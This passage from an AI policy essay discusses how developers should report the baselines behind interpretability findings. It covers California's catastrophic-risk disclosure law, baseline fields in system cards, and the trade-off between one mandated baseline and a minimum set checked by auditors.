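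The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That might cover a developer that knew its finding disappeared under another suitable baseline but didn't report this. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer could argue that it had followed common practice. That defence will be fairly strong as long as few researchers report alternative baselines.

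Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and report how far those third parties were involved. The proposed audits would have tested whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so auditors would have checked baselines only where a protocol covered them.

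#### Adding a field to system cards

Developers can satisfy California's publication rule within a system card, the document that many of them already publish with a new model. The card would therefore be a convenient place for a baseline field, and adding one would not require new legislation. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is a possible starting point. It draws on both the EU Code and the California law and sets out sample commitments for developers, including the Code's standards of validity and reproducibility.

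For each interpretability result that the developer cites as a reason to release the model, the field could contain the seven entries from the refusal-head table. An outside reviewer should be able to see the underlying data even if the public version leaves out dangerous prompts. Without this review, the developer could easily fill the field with a standard paragraph about "appropriate baselines".

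### One mandated baseline or a minimum set

A regulator could avoid arguments over which baseline is suitable by requiring everyone to use the same one. Results would be easier to compare, and developers couldn't pick a baseline to make their models look safer, but no single baseline suits every question about safety.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes software for explaining model outputs, illustrates the problem with a simple linear model. Shapley values were as expected when zeros replaced absent features, but very different when the background was 100 points drawn at random between 0 and 10. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3. Its credit is 2 × 3 = 6 relative to zero, but 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 relative to an average background value of 5. The paper adds that choosing zero here depended on already knowing how the model worked, knowledge that people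 explaining a real model usually lack.

An analysis required to use zeros as the baseline would also have missed the refusal head. Averaging over harmless requests would have revealed it, but that baseline would be wrong for studying how the model tells a biological threat from a chemical one. And if developers know the required baseline in advance, they can keep adjusting the analysis, or even the model, until the result under that baseline looks good.

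A minimum set avoids some of these problems. It would name the kinds of comparison that each type of claim needs and leave the exact data to the researcher:

- For a claim about a component, replace its activation with one from a matched natural prompt and with an average over a stated set of prompts.
- For a claim about which words caused an output, use an empty input and a natural prompt without the property in question.
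- For a probe, test it against harmless examples with the same topic and format, and against ordinary traffic.
- For a steering vector, compare it with no steering, with several vectors from unrelated sentences and with a vector for a competing concept.

The extra computing time varies a lot. Testing one head with two replacements takes about twice as long as testing it with one, which is trivial. Running a circuit search on 100 resampled datasets with two baselines takes 200 searches. It would make sense to require the set of baselines only for results that a developer cites in a safety decision. For ordinary research papers, a checklist question and released code are probably enough. Joshi and colleagues likewise say they do not want their checklist to discourage exploratory work.

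Developers could still meet a minimum-set requirement with two nearly identical baselines, such as averages over overlapping sets of prompts. The results would agree, and the finding would look robust. An auditor can make this much harder by adding a baseline of its own after the developer submits its results. For a claim that supports a release decision, combining a fixed list with an auditor's choice seems better than using either alone, because the list keeps results comparable and the developer can't prepare for the extra test.

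The rule should also allow exceptions, since some behaviours have no good matched prompt. In those cases, a developer could omit the comparison and explain why, as NeurIPS authors do when they answer "no". The auditor could then accept the explanation or try to write the missing prompt.
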